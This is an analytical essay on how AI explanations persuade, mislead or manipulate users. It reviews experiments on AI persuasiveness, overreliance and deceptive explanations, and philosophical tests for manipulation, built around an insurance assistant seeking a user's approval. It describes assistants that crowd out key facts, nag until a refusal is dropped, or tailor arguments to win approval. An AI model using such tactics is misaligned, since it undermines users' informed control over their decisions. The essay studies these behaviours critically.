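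Chwang's standard suggests that an AI assistant can check a user's approval by describing the choice the other way round. In the insurance example, after the user approves a saving of $2,520 a year, the assistant could describe the same choice as paying an extra $210 a month to keep the deductible at $1,000 instead of $7,000. If the user now hesitates, their approval depended on the wording, and the assistant should help them think through the decision before cancelling a policy they can't get back. The hesitation doesn't necessarily reveal their true preference, because the new description is also a frame.

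## How AI explanations change decisions

Experiments on political persuasion suggest that much of AI's ability to change people's minds comes from how much more it can say than a person can. A language model can write several hundred words in under a second and answer each objection at the same length, whereas a surgeon with ten minutes can mention only a limited number of facts.

### Claim density

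In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They instructed every model to persuade the person of a particular position. Afterwards people rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

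Each model also received one of eight strategies at random. Agreement rose by 8.3 points when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when it was told to focus on facts and evidence. Some techniques that had worked for human campaigners, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

Claim density, the number of checkable factual claims made in a conversation, seems to best explain the differences in persuasiveness. Each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in agreement, and claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all versions tested. But the researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, so something else about a fact-heavy style may explain part of the effect.

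An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 percent of the claims accurate. However, the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78 percent were accurate. So the instruction to use facts raised the number of true claims per conversation from at most eight to roughly 15, and the number of false ones from at most two to roughly ten.

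The falsehoods themselves may not have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims, since a model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of good evidence.

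### AI against expert persuaders

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the political experiments, the AI systems had instructions to persuade by providing information.

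| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win cash prizes. Later, 43 of them returned for another eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their deficit against the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own improvement of one point could easily have been chance.

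Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed had a much larger effect, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their enjoyment of the conversation fell only about half as much.

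Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies an increase from about three to about four and a half. They then persuaded people as well as a slowed-down AI that made 12 claims. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better. The restriction on the AI also changed both the length and speed of its messages, so we can't tell which mattered more.

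The AI's advantage also appeared when people made a small decision with real money. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring about political opinions but less so about approvals, because an agent can act on an approval within seconds. In the insurance example, an explanation that persuades the user for just one afternoon gives the assistant enough time to cancel a policy the family can't buy back.

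### Why a volume of facts is hard to classify

Persuasion, as defined earlier, offers people reasons they can inspect and reject. A single checkable claim fits this definition well. But nobody could have checked all 37 claims during one of the political conversations. These typically lasted 14 minutes, so the claims would have come at a rate of one every 23 seconds, including the time people spent typing their replies.

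People also couldn't tell which claims were false. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, as evidence should. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. The first two look like ordinary persuasion, but the third looks more like exploiting a weakness in people's reasoning, since anyone with enough time can make a long list for a bad proposal. The data aren't enough to tell the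 three apart, and all of them may operate in the same conversation.

Suppose the insurance assistant gives the user thirty true facts about the cheaper policy, such as its network of doctors, its app and its complaint record, and mentions the $7,000 deductible once. It has disclosed everything material. After reading this explanation, one user may click "approve" because there are so many points in the policy's favor, even though the deductible matters more than most of the other facts combined. Another may approve because their own doctor is in the network, which is a good reason.

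### Explanations and overreliance

Most assistants give advice and the reasons for it, without setting out to win an argument. Researchers have studied whether such explanations help people use the advice well or produce overreliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

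None of the explanations significantly improved people's accuracy. People followed the predictions more often when they saw explanations, but the increase over seeing the prediction alone was statistically significant only for the neutral style. The extremely persuasive explanations, some of which used exaggerated and manipulative language, may have put people off.

An exploratory analysis suggests why more reliance didn't bring more accuracy: much of the increase occurred when the AI was wrong. Imagine an AI that is right 70 percent of the time. If explanations make people 3 percentage points more likely to follow its correct predictions and 7 points more likely to follow its wrong ones, the gain and the loss cancel out:

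0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0

An explanation can contain both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants could follow an explanation but generally couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw one kind of explanation, or none, and judged whether the answers were right.

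| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| The AI's step-by-step reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

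In Palod and colleagues' study, people told right answers from wrong ones somewhat better with any explanation than with none, and about equally well with step-by-step reasoning and with arguments for and against. The paper nevertheless concludes that only the arguments for and against really helped people do this. Those arguments were best at stopping people from accepting wrong answers, which is more useful when a wrong approval has serious consequences. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so chance could account for differences of this size.

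Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations helped. When they saw only arguments for the AI's answer, they said 83 percent of the time that these helped them understand how it had reached that answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the step-by-step reasoning. But a different model had written the arguments after the first one answered, so they could not have been a record of how the first model reached its answer.

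### When an explanation helps

Whether an explanation is useful also depends on the task. In *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a grid. They answered alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either a short written account or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 percent) after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation.

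Cohen and colleagues then compared different kinds of support, with 20 students using each and an AI that was right six times out of ten. On the visual puzzles, people with a written explanation were right 57.0 percent of the time, and people who instead saw the AI's probability for each option were right 60.5 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people with written explanations still found the right answer 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those with probabilities. The revised paper reports that the differences in recovering from errors were not statistically significant, so they are not strong evidence that explanations hide errors.

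On logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, the AI's written explanations helped people most. People who saw them were right 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the AI alone and 48.5 percent for people who saw only its answer. Explanations by human experts helped less, and probabilities did not help at all, perhaps because the AI often assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers. People who saw the AI's explanations also corrected more of its errors than the other groups did. However, the paper reports identical test statistics for this result and for accuracy, so the test of error correction warrants some caution.

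A plausible reason for the contrast is that people can check a written argument about a written question. If the explanation misreads a premise, they can compare it with the original on the screen. To check a written description of a visual pattern, they have to translate it back into shapes. And however carefully they read, they can't tell whether a particular student passed a course. Cohen and colleagues explain the first two cases similarly, but note that the two tasks also used different models and explanations, so the experiments can't isolate the cause.

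By this reasoning, the insurance assistant's explanation should help with the arithmetic, which the user can redo, but may mislead about the family's future health, which nobody can look up. For example, "You have claimed little in recent years" sounds like a reason to expect low bills, but the user can only verify the past claims.

### Explanations for wrong answers

The danger is clearest when an AI argues for something false. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated statements, including news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an older model. The researchers had prompted it to justify either the right verdict or the wrong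 one.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's starting beliefs. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. The comparison between explanations and bare verdicts is better evidence, because both pushed people in the same direction.

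Participants were less convinced by explanations whose reasons did not logically support the conclusion, so they evidently checked some of the reasoning. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, and checking its logic won't reveal that. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against misleading explanations.

"Deceptive" here means only that the explanation supported the wrong verdict. It does not imply that GPT-3 aimed to mislead. An assistant that was simply mistaken could give the same sort of explanation, and the user would face the same problem.

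### Tailoring and tone

An assistant that knows a lot about its user can choose the reasons most likely to move them. In political conversations, this has made little difference. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told models about people's existing opinions and, in some versions, details such as their age and party. Personalizing the conversations this way added an average of 0.4 points to the shift in agreement, and no method added more than one point.

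Tailoring had a clearer effect on a financial choice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three unnamed pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for its own ranking, and ranked them again. For half of them, the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values while recommending the same ranking on the same evidence. Of these, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the others. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking.

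Tailoring an explanation can be useful because different risks matter to different people. But in this experiment, the researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, regardless of who the participant was, so tailoring made a recommendation more convincing without making it more suitable. An AI that can tailor an argument for any ranking to any investor can presumably do the same for insurance policies.

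Tailoring changed how people ranked the stocks but did not detectably change how likely they said they were to invest in each one. It may have swayed choices between stocks that people liked about equally. People judged a tailored AI no more trustworthy, intelligent or correct than an untailored one, so a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would probably miss the influence.

Tone seems to matter less than content. Rahman and colleagues separately had the AI match its communication style to each user's personality, and this had no reliable effect on users' rankings. In the 2026 political study, people who relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that differences in such language did not explain why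 the AI was more persuasive.

One hypothesis is that people may argue back less against an AI because its long, rapid messages leave them less opportunity to think of objections. This is plausible but unproven. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny usually fade faster, yet after several months 14 percent of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the human persuaders' effect.

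### Whether it helps to tell people

One remedy is to tell people that something is influencing them, though a general notice may do little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Gallegos and others in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The investors who heard tailored arguments recognized the tailoring and rated its influence on their decision higher than the others did (5.2 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but the arguments still swayed them. They gave these ratings afterwards, so we don't know whether a warning beforehand would have made them more careful.

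More specific warnings look promising. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half of them saw a notice after the AI's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the screen marked suspect replies, and they could open these to see which words to watch, how the tactic might be working on them and what hidden aim it served. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the AI's aim than those of people who saw no warnings.

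This protection would be hard to offer outside the laboratory. The researchers gave the warning system access to the AI's own plan for each reply, so it did not have to detect tactics itself. When they tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance would predict. A developer can disclose a known incentive without a detector, for example that an insurer pays a commission on the cheaper policy, but may not know about an incentive that arose by accident in training.

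Also, everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative AI, so rejecting its advice was always sensible. A warning that made people distrust all advice would have produced the same 78 percent. To find out whether people had become more discerning, researchers would need to mix good advisers with bad ones and include some false alarms. Palod and colleagues did test both right and wrong answers, which is one reason to take their two-sided explanations seriously despite the small groups.

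### Evidence closer to ordinary use

Much of this evidence comes from both political studies, the stock experiment and the hidden-aim experiment, where the models were instructed to persuade. In the headline experiment, the researchers chose which verdict the model would defend. These results show what AI explanations can do, but not how often an ordinary assistant's explanations have these effects, or in which direction.

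The political study's conditions were also unusual, because it paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Outside the study, they might have stopped after two. An approval request is often a single message, which tends to be less persuasive than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

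An AI's explanations can also affect decisions when nobody has told it to persuade. For the neutral explanations in the student and income experiment, Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o only for a prediction and the reason for it, much as an ordinary user might, and those explanations increased reliance. Palod and colleagues describe two other studies. Kim and others found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, although citing sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. Steyvers and others found that people overestimated language models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations.

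Direct evidence about everyday conversations is sparse. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies to argue that ordinary exchanges can shift people's political views, including a 2026 paper by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots that weren't instructed to persuade. Rahman and colleagues cite a NerdWallet survey of Americans who had followed financial advice from generative AI. One in five had acted immediately, without asking a follow-up question, and nearly a third said the advice had hurt their finances. The survey can't show whether the explanations were to blame or whether these people would have done better without the advice.

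These experiments also don't cover months of use. Someone who consults the same assistant every day may learn where it tends to go wrong, or may come to trust it as they would a friend. The effect of one conversation fades, but these studies didn't measure what happens when people talk to the assistant again the next day.

A more direct test would use an ordinary assistant with no instruction to persuade. The assistant would propose some changes that suit the user and some that don't, such as a cheaper insurance policy for a healthy family and the same policy for a family with a chronically ill child. Researchers could compare how often people approved each proposal with and without the assistant's explanation. If explanations raised approval only for the healthy family, they would be informing people, but an equal rise for both families would mean they were persuading people whether or not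 the policy suited them.

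## Tests for telling explanation from manipulation

We can't tell whether an explanation was manipulative just by looking at the decision it led to. An assistant might manipulate parents, for instance by frightening them, into a policy that happens to suit their family. A fair explanation can also end badly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but can't know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

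Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that there is no sharp way to tell at all. Armstrong points out that almost any AI system that isn't indifferent to what people do has some reason to influence them. An agent that can't act until the user approves has an obvious one. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Good explainers simplify, leave things out, choose a helpful order and stress what the listener might otherwise miss.
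2. Skilled manipulators do all of this too.
3. Truthfulness doesn't separate them. People can manipulate others with nothing but true statements, and even with the whole truth if they choose the order.
4. So there is no sharp boundary between explaining and manipulating.
5. Extreme manipulation is still clearly different from explanation, so it can help to ban particular extreme practices.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. Surgeons and knife attackers both cut people with sharp blades, but we can tell them apart in other ways. One critic replied similarly to Armstrong that the failure of a few simple definitions doesn't show that no definition exists. People have suggested at least five tests, of which truthfulness is the simplest.

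### Whether every statement is true

Many people think of manipulation as a kind of deception. Simon (2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion on that basis in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that an influence is manipulative if it deceives a person and goes against their presumed will.

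This test works well for plain lies. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of someone who gets their partner to clean the house by falsely saying that their mother is coming to visit. The partner's decision to clean is rational, but it is based on a false belief.

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, describes a case where nobody lies. Corrigibility means, roughly, that an AI helps its user and keeps the user in control. An ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide a fortune among several grandnephews and asks a valet for the family photo albums. There are too many to look through, so the valet can change the will by putting unflattering photos of one grandnephew on top. A representative selection would be fairer. Better still, the valet could first ask how the billionaire wants to judge the grandnephews.

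We could strengthen the test by requiring the speaker to include any true facts that the listener would consider relevant. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives a reason to do this. Anna is arguing with Bob for a strongly pro-choice position on abortion. She knows facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob doubt her position, but she thinks they shouldn't, so she deliberately withholds them. Everything she says is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey still considers this manipulation, because Bob has no reason to expect her to withhold such facts. Putting them in the fine print so that Bob will overlook them would be no better. In the insurance example, an assistant convinced that the cheaper policy is best might play down the $7,000 deductible for fear that the user would overreact to it.

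Breakey makes an exception for salespeople, because people expect them to give only one side and know to look elsewhere for the other. An assistant that presents itself as working for the user can't rely on this excuse. Breakey also allows speakers with little time to concentrate on what they consider their most telling points, though this excuse weakens as the conversation gets longer. An AI is never short of time, but its user may be, so it still has to choose what to put first, and a rule about truth doesn't settle that choice.

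### Whether the listener understands better

Armstrong suggests that explanation may differ from manipulation only in whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better, and considers this very hard to measure. One critic replied that teachers seem to manage it. Teachers do measure understanding, although studies of patients' comprehension show that scores depend heavily on the questions asked. The test is easy to apply to the photo albums, because a billionaire who sees only the unflattering pictures of a nephew will end up with a less accurate view of him.

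People can understand more and choose worse. In an example from a reply to Armstrong, someone chooses repeatedly between two options, A and B, whose payoffs vary. They expect an average payoff of 1 from A and 2 from B. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3, so they are too optimistic about both but rightly choose B.

Suppose someone now shows them four real results from B, which average 2/3, and none from A. They revise their estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If their uncertainty about B's average and the random variation in its results both have a variance of 1, their original estimate counts for as much as a single result. Their new estimate for B is therefore

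(2 + 4 × 2/3) / 5 ≈ 0.93

They still expect 1 from A, so they switch to it and lose an average of 1/6 every time they choose.

| | Estimate before | Estimate after | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Option B | 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| B's advantage over A | 1 | −0.07 | 0.17 |

Their estimate of B has become much more accurate. Their estimate of B's advantage is also closer to the truth, off by 0.23 instead of 0.83, but it has changed sign and now wrongly favors A. Three such results would have left the options level, so someone who wanted them to switch would have needed only a fourth. Also showing them four results from A, averaging 1/2, would have prevented the mistake by lowering their estimate of A to (1 + 4 × 1/2) / 5 = 0.6.

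The critic who proposed this example thinks doing it on purpose would be manipulation. An insurance assistant could do the same thing by describing four real cases of the user's current insurer paying a claim late, without looking for any involving the new insurer. A user who had thought too highly of both insurers would then have a more realistic view of only the current one, and might switch to the worse one.

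A stricter test would be whether the listener can now tell which option is better. But applying it requires knowing the right answer, which for an insurance policy depends on the family's future health and how much they mind risk. An assistant could also pass by leading the user to the right answer by any means. Armstrong similarly worries that rewarding an AI for improving people's understanding encourages it to aim for a particular state of mind in the listener, as manipulators do.

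### Whether the speaker aims at a verdict

Manipulation may depend on whether the speaker is trying to get a particular decision. In another version of Breakey's example, Anna leaves out the same facts, but only because she thinks they are a distraction and wants a good discussion. Breakey doesn't consider this manipulation, because Anna isn't trying to win. Bob hears the same words in both versions, so the difference can't be how true they are or how much he learns from them.

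A commenter on *The limits of corrigibility* draws the same distinction for AI. Suppose a billionaire wants to give to charity, and an AI suggests choosing one with low administrative costs. This is fine if the AI has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, but not if it prefers that criterion because it makes charities easier for the AI to evaluate.

Taken literally, this test is too strict, because a surgeon who openly recommends an operation is aiming at a verdict. It can also be too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes software that tries out different layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones sell the most. The software has no human-like intentions, but it could end up with methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers might reply that this only resembles manipulation. Michael Klenk argues instead that carelessness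 can be enough, so that people manipulate when they disregard whether their method reveals good reasons to the listener. That seems the most useful answer for AI developers, because it is often unclear what an AI system intends, but outsiders can ask whether the company took care over how the system influences people.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raises a more basic objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes sees a lot to like in the idea of an AI that gives people relevant information but has no stake in what they end up wanting, but rejects it. Byrnes expects the AI's most important job to be discovering surprising truths and explaining them. To do that well, it has to notice when people are confused and look for better ways to explain, so it has to care what they end up believing. Since beliefs and desires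 are entangled, it will influence their desires too.

One reply is that an AI can care whether people understand without caring what they decide. For the insurance assistant, this would make a practical difference:

- Suppose the user understands the $7,000 deductible and refuses the switch. An assistant that cares only about understanding has finished its job. One that is after approval looks for another argument.
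- Suppose the user approves because they wrongly believe they can buy the old policy back. The first assistant corrects them, while the other has no reason to.
- Suppose the user refuses because they wrongly believe the new policy excludes their daughter's asthma. Both assistants correct this mistake, so it doesn't help to tell them apart.

Developers could therefore test an assistant on simulated users who make some mistakes that lead them to approve and others that keep them from approving. If the assistant corrected the second kind more often, it would be aiming at approval, whatever its explanations sounded like.

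Caring about understanding isn't enough, because the assistant still chooses what to explain. A speaker could sincerely want someone to understand option B and never mention option A. The topics need to come from somewhere else, such as the user's own questions. One commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly proposes that AIs could try to influence people's beliefs on questions they had asked, without considering what those people would do as a result. An AI concerned about the outcome would state its concern openly and argue for it, instead of framing the discussion to get the result it preferred. The commenter accepts that these limits would make AIs less helpful. For example, a user who doesn't know about the deductible won't ask about it, so the assistant would also need a list of things to mention every time.

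Sometimes understanding the facts practically settles the decision. A vegetarian who learns that the soup contains beef stock will refuse it, and a waiter who mentions the stock knows this. The waiter does nothing wrong, because the fact is a good reason to refuse and the waiter adds nothing to it. The reply to Byrnes therefore seems sound for most approvals, which concern one action and a short list of facts. It is less convincing for long conversations about what someone should want.

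### Whether the influence works through reasoning

El-Sayed and colleagues define two kinds of AI output that are likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behavior. Rationally persuasive outputs rely on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs misrepresent information or exploit biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Both definitions depend on what an output is likely to do, so people can apply them without working out what the AI intended.

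Subliminal advertising would clearly be manipulation if it worked as well as people imagine, because it would make someone buy a drink without giving them any reason to. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ordinary manipulation rarely bypasses reasoning so completely. The victim of a guilt trip, for example, may think hard about what to do. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulative would be too broad, because it would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs and dressing well for a job interview.

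Anna's case is also awkward for this test, because she gives Bob good arguments and he may reason about them carefully. The philosopher Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators generally exploit people's reasoning rather than bypass it, arranging things so that it leads people astray.

Philosophers have therefore tried to say more exactly what goes wrong. On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. In a 1996 version by Robert Noggle, a belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and a person's attention if too much of it goes to something less relevant. This fits the insurance example well, since an assistant that keeps returning to the $2,520 saving may leave the user with only true beliefs but draws their attention away from the deductible. But someone still has to decide how much attention the deductible deserves.

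On pressure accounts, a manipulator makes it unpleasant to refuse, but not unpleasant enough to be coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor has made it clear that they would be upset by a refusal. The patient may have no false beliefs. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) observes that each account covers only some of the clear cases of manipulation.

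Noggle's more recent solution is that all manipulation induces a mistake, which is a faulty state of mind in the case of trickery and giving in against one's better judgement in the case of pressure. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because a parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may have sensibly judged that some peace is worth the money.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because people often mix reasons with manipulation. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. A long list of true facts, like the thirty about the cheaper policy, can persuade one person through their reasoning and another without it, so a developer can't always classify the list just by reading it.

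### Whether the influence would survive disclosure

Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test", which asks whether a method of influence would still work if the listener understood and consented to it. Anna's method would fail, because if she told Bob that she was leaving out some true facts in case he drew the wrong conclusion, he would ask what they were. The valet's trick with the photos wouldn't work either.

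Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. A nutrition label therefore isn't manipulative, but putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, though Susser and colleagues add that it may still be justified.

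Some manipulation is done openly. A teenager nagging for a phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Susser and colleagues suspect that when guilt or temptation is obvious, someone has usually tried to hide it and failed. They argue that once people notice an influence, they can take it into account. That may be true of flattery, but nagging works because refusing becomes tiring, and knowing this doesn't make it any less tiring. In the stock experiment, many investors recognized that the AI was tailoring its arguments and were still swayed.

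Some harmless influences also work only if the other person doesn't think about them. People do small things to put an insecure person at ease, and announcing them would often spoil the effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen counts many of these as manipulation but sees nothing wrong with them.

In a comment on *The limits of corrigibility*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that the user ask the AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If the AI says it wants the user to believe something, the user can object and the AI should stop. If it gives a misleading answer, further questions will probably expose inconsistencies. To keep manipulating the user, the AI would then have to invent more lies to support the first, which Christiano thinks is sharply different from cooperating.

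Armstrong replies that true answers can mislead too, since the valet could truthfully claim to be helping the billionaire write the will. Another commenter describes a harder case, where the AI is completely honest but gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument. It tries to make its case easy to follow, which also makes the case very convincing. The user could ask many questions, get honest answers to all of them, and still come to believe something false. This looks more like an error than manipulation, but the user is no better off.

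An insurance assistant could apply the test before every important approval. It might tell the user that it had put the saving first because they asked to cut costs, and that the best reason to refuse was the $7,000 deductible. If the user still approved, the approval wouldn't depend on their overlooking the order. The test only works for influences the assistant can identify. If it had learned in training that a certain phrasing gets more approvals, it might not be able to report this.

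### Four ways to propose the same switch

To compare the tests, suppose the insurance assistant proposes the switch in one of four ways.

- In the plain version, it gives both premiums and both deductibles, explains when the switch would lose money, and recommends it.
- In the crowded version, it is after approval, so it lists thirty true facts in the new policy's favor and mentions the deductible once in the middle.
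- In the nagging version, it explains everything clearly, but the user refuses. It then asks again every morning until the user gives in.
- In the mistaken version, it has honestly misread the new deductible as $2,000.

The crowded and nagging versions seem manipulative, while the other two don't.

| Test | Plain | Crowded | Nagging | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
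| The user understands better | Pass | Probably pass | Pass | Probably fail |
| The assistant isn't after a particular verdict | Pass, if it would accept a refusal | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The influence works through reasoning | Pass | Doubtful | Fail | Pass |
| The influence would survive disclosure | Pass | Probably fail | Pass | Pass |

Asking about the assistant's aim gives the right answer every time, and asking about reasoning comes close. But the aim is clear here only because the descriptions state it. With a real assistant, people would have to infer it from behavior, such as which mistakes the assistant corrects. An assistant might also write crowded explanations because training had favored whatever users approved, without having anything we would call an aim. It would then pass the test about aims, although its explanations were just as misleading. The checks on truth and understanding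 do worst, though they are probably the easiest to carry out.

### Whether manipulation can be defined

Byrnes doubts that anyone will find a precise definition of manipulation that helps to control powerful AI. Byrnes thinks people call something manipulation when a person's action seems to come from someone else's will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the result seems to be Bob's doing. This treats a person's will as having no earlier causes, but people's wants do have causes, such as their biology and circumstances. The better an AI could predict those causes, the less sense it would make to say that a choice really came from the person. An AI that understood people extremely well might therefore have little use for the concept of manipulation.

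Byrnes also argues that "counsel" and "manipulation" are partly flattering and unflattering names for the same thing. People who are good at influencing others tend to think they are giving counsel or inspiration. Byrnes's example is the self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, whose title avoids the word "manipulate". An AI that followed a rule against manipulation might similarly come to see whatever it was doing as helpful advice.

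A commenter objects that the central case needs no theory of free will. In that case, one party tells another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably create false beliefs, and the other acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first party. This is a reasonably precise definition of deception, and it covers the lie about the mother's visit. But as a test for manipulation, it doesn't cover nagging, and it is hard to apply to the choice between A and B, where the person's estimates became more accurate.

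Cohen reaches a conclusion close to Armstrong's from a different argument. On this view, cases of manipulation resemble one another without sharing any single feature. They tend to exploit psychological weaknesses, lack transparency and have effects the person doesn't want, among other things, but an influence can have more or fewer of these features, each to a varying degree. So there is no clear point at which influence becomes manipulation, although we can still recognize clear cases of manipulation and of acceptable influence.

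A vague concept can still support a rule. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, proposes a right against certain forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is good enough. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a similar approach in a 2023 text of the European Union's AI rules, which would ban purposefully manipulative techniques only if they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead that person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would not cover a lot of milder steering. It is debatable whether a family left $3,480 worse off by a bad year has suffered significant harm.

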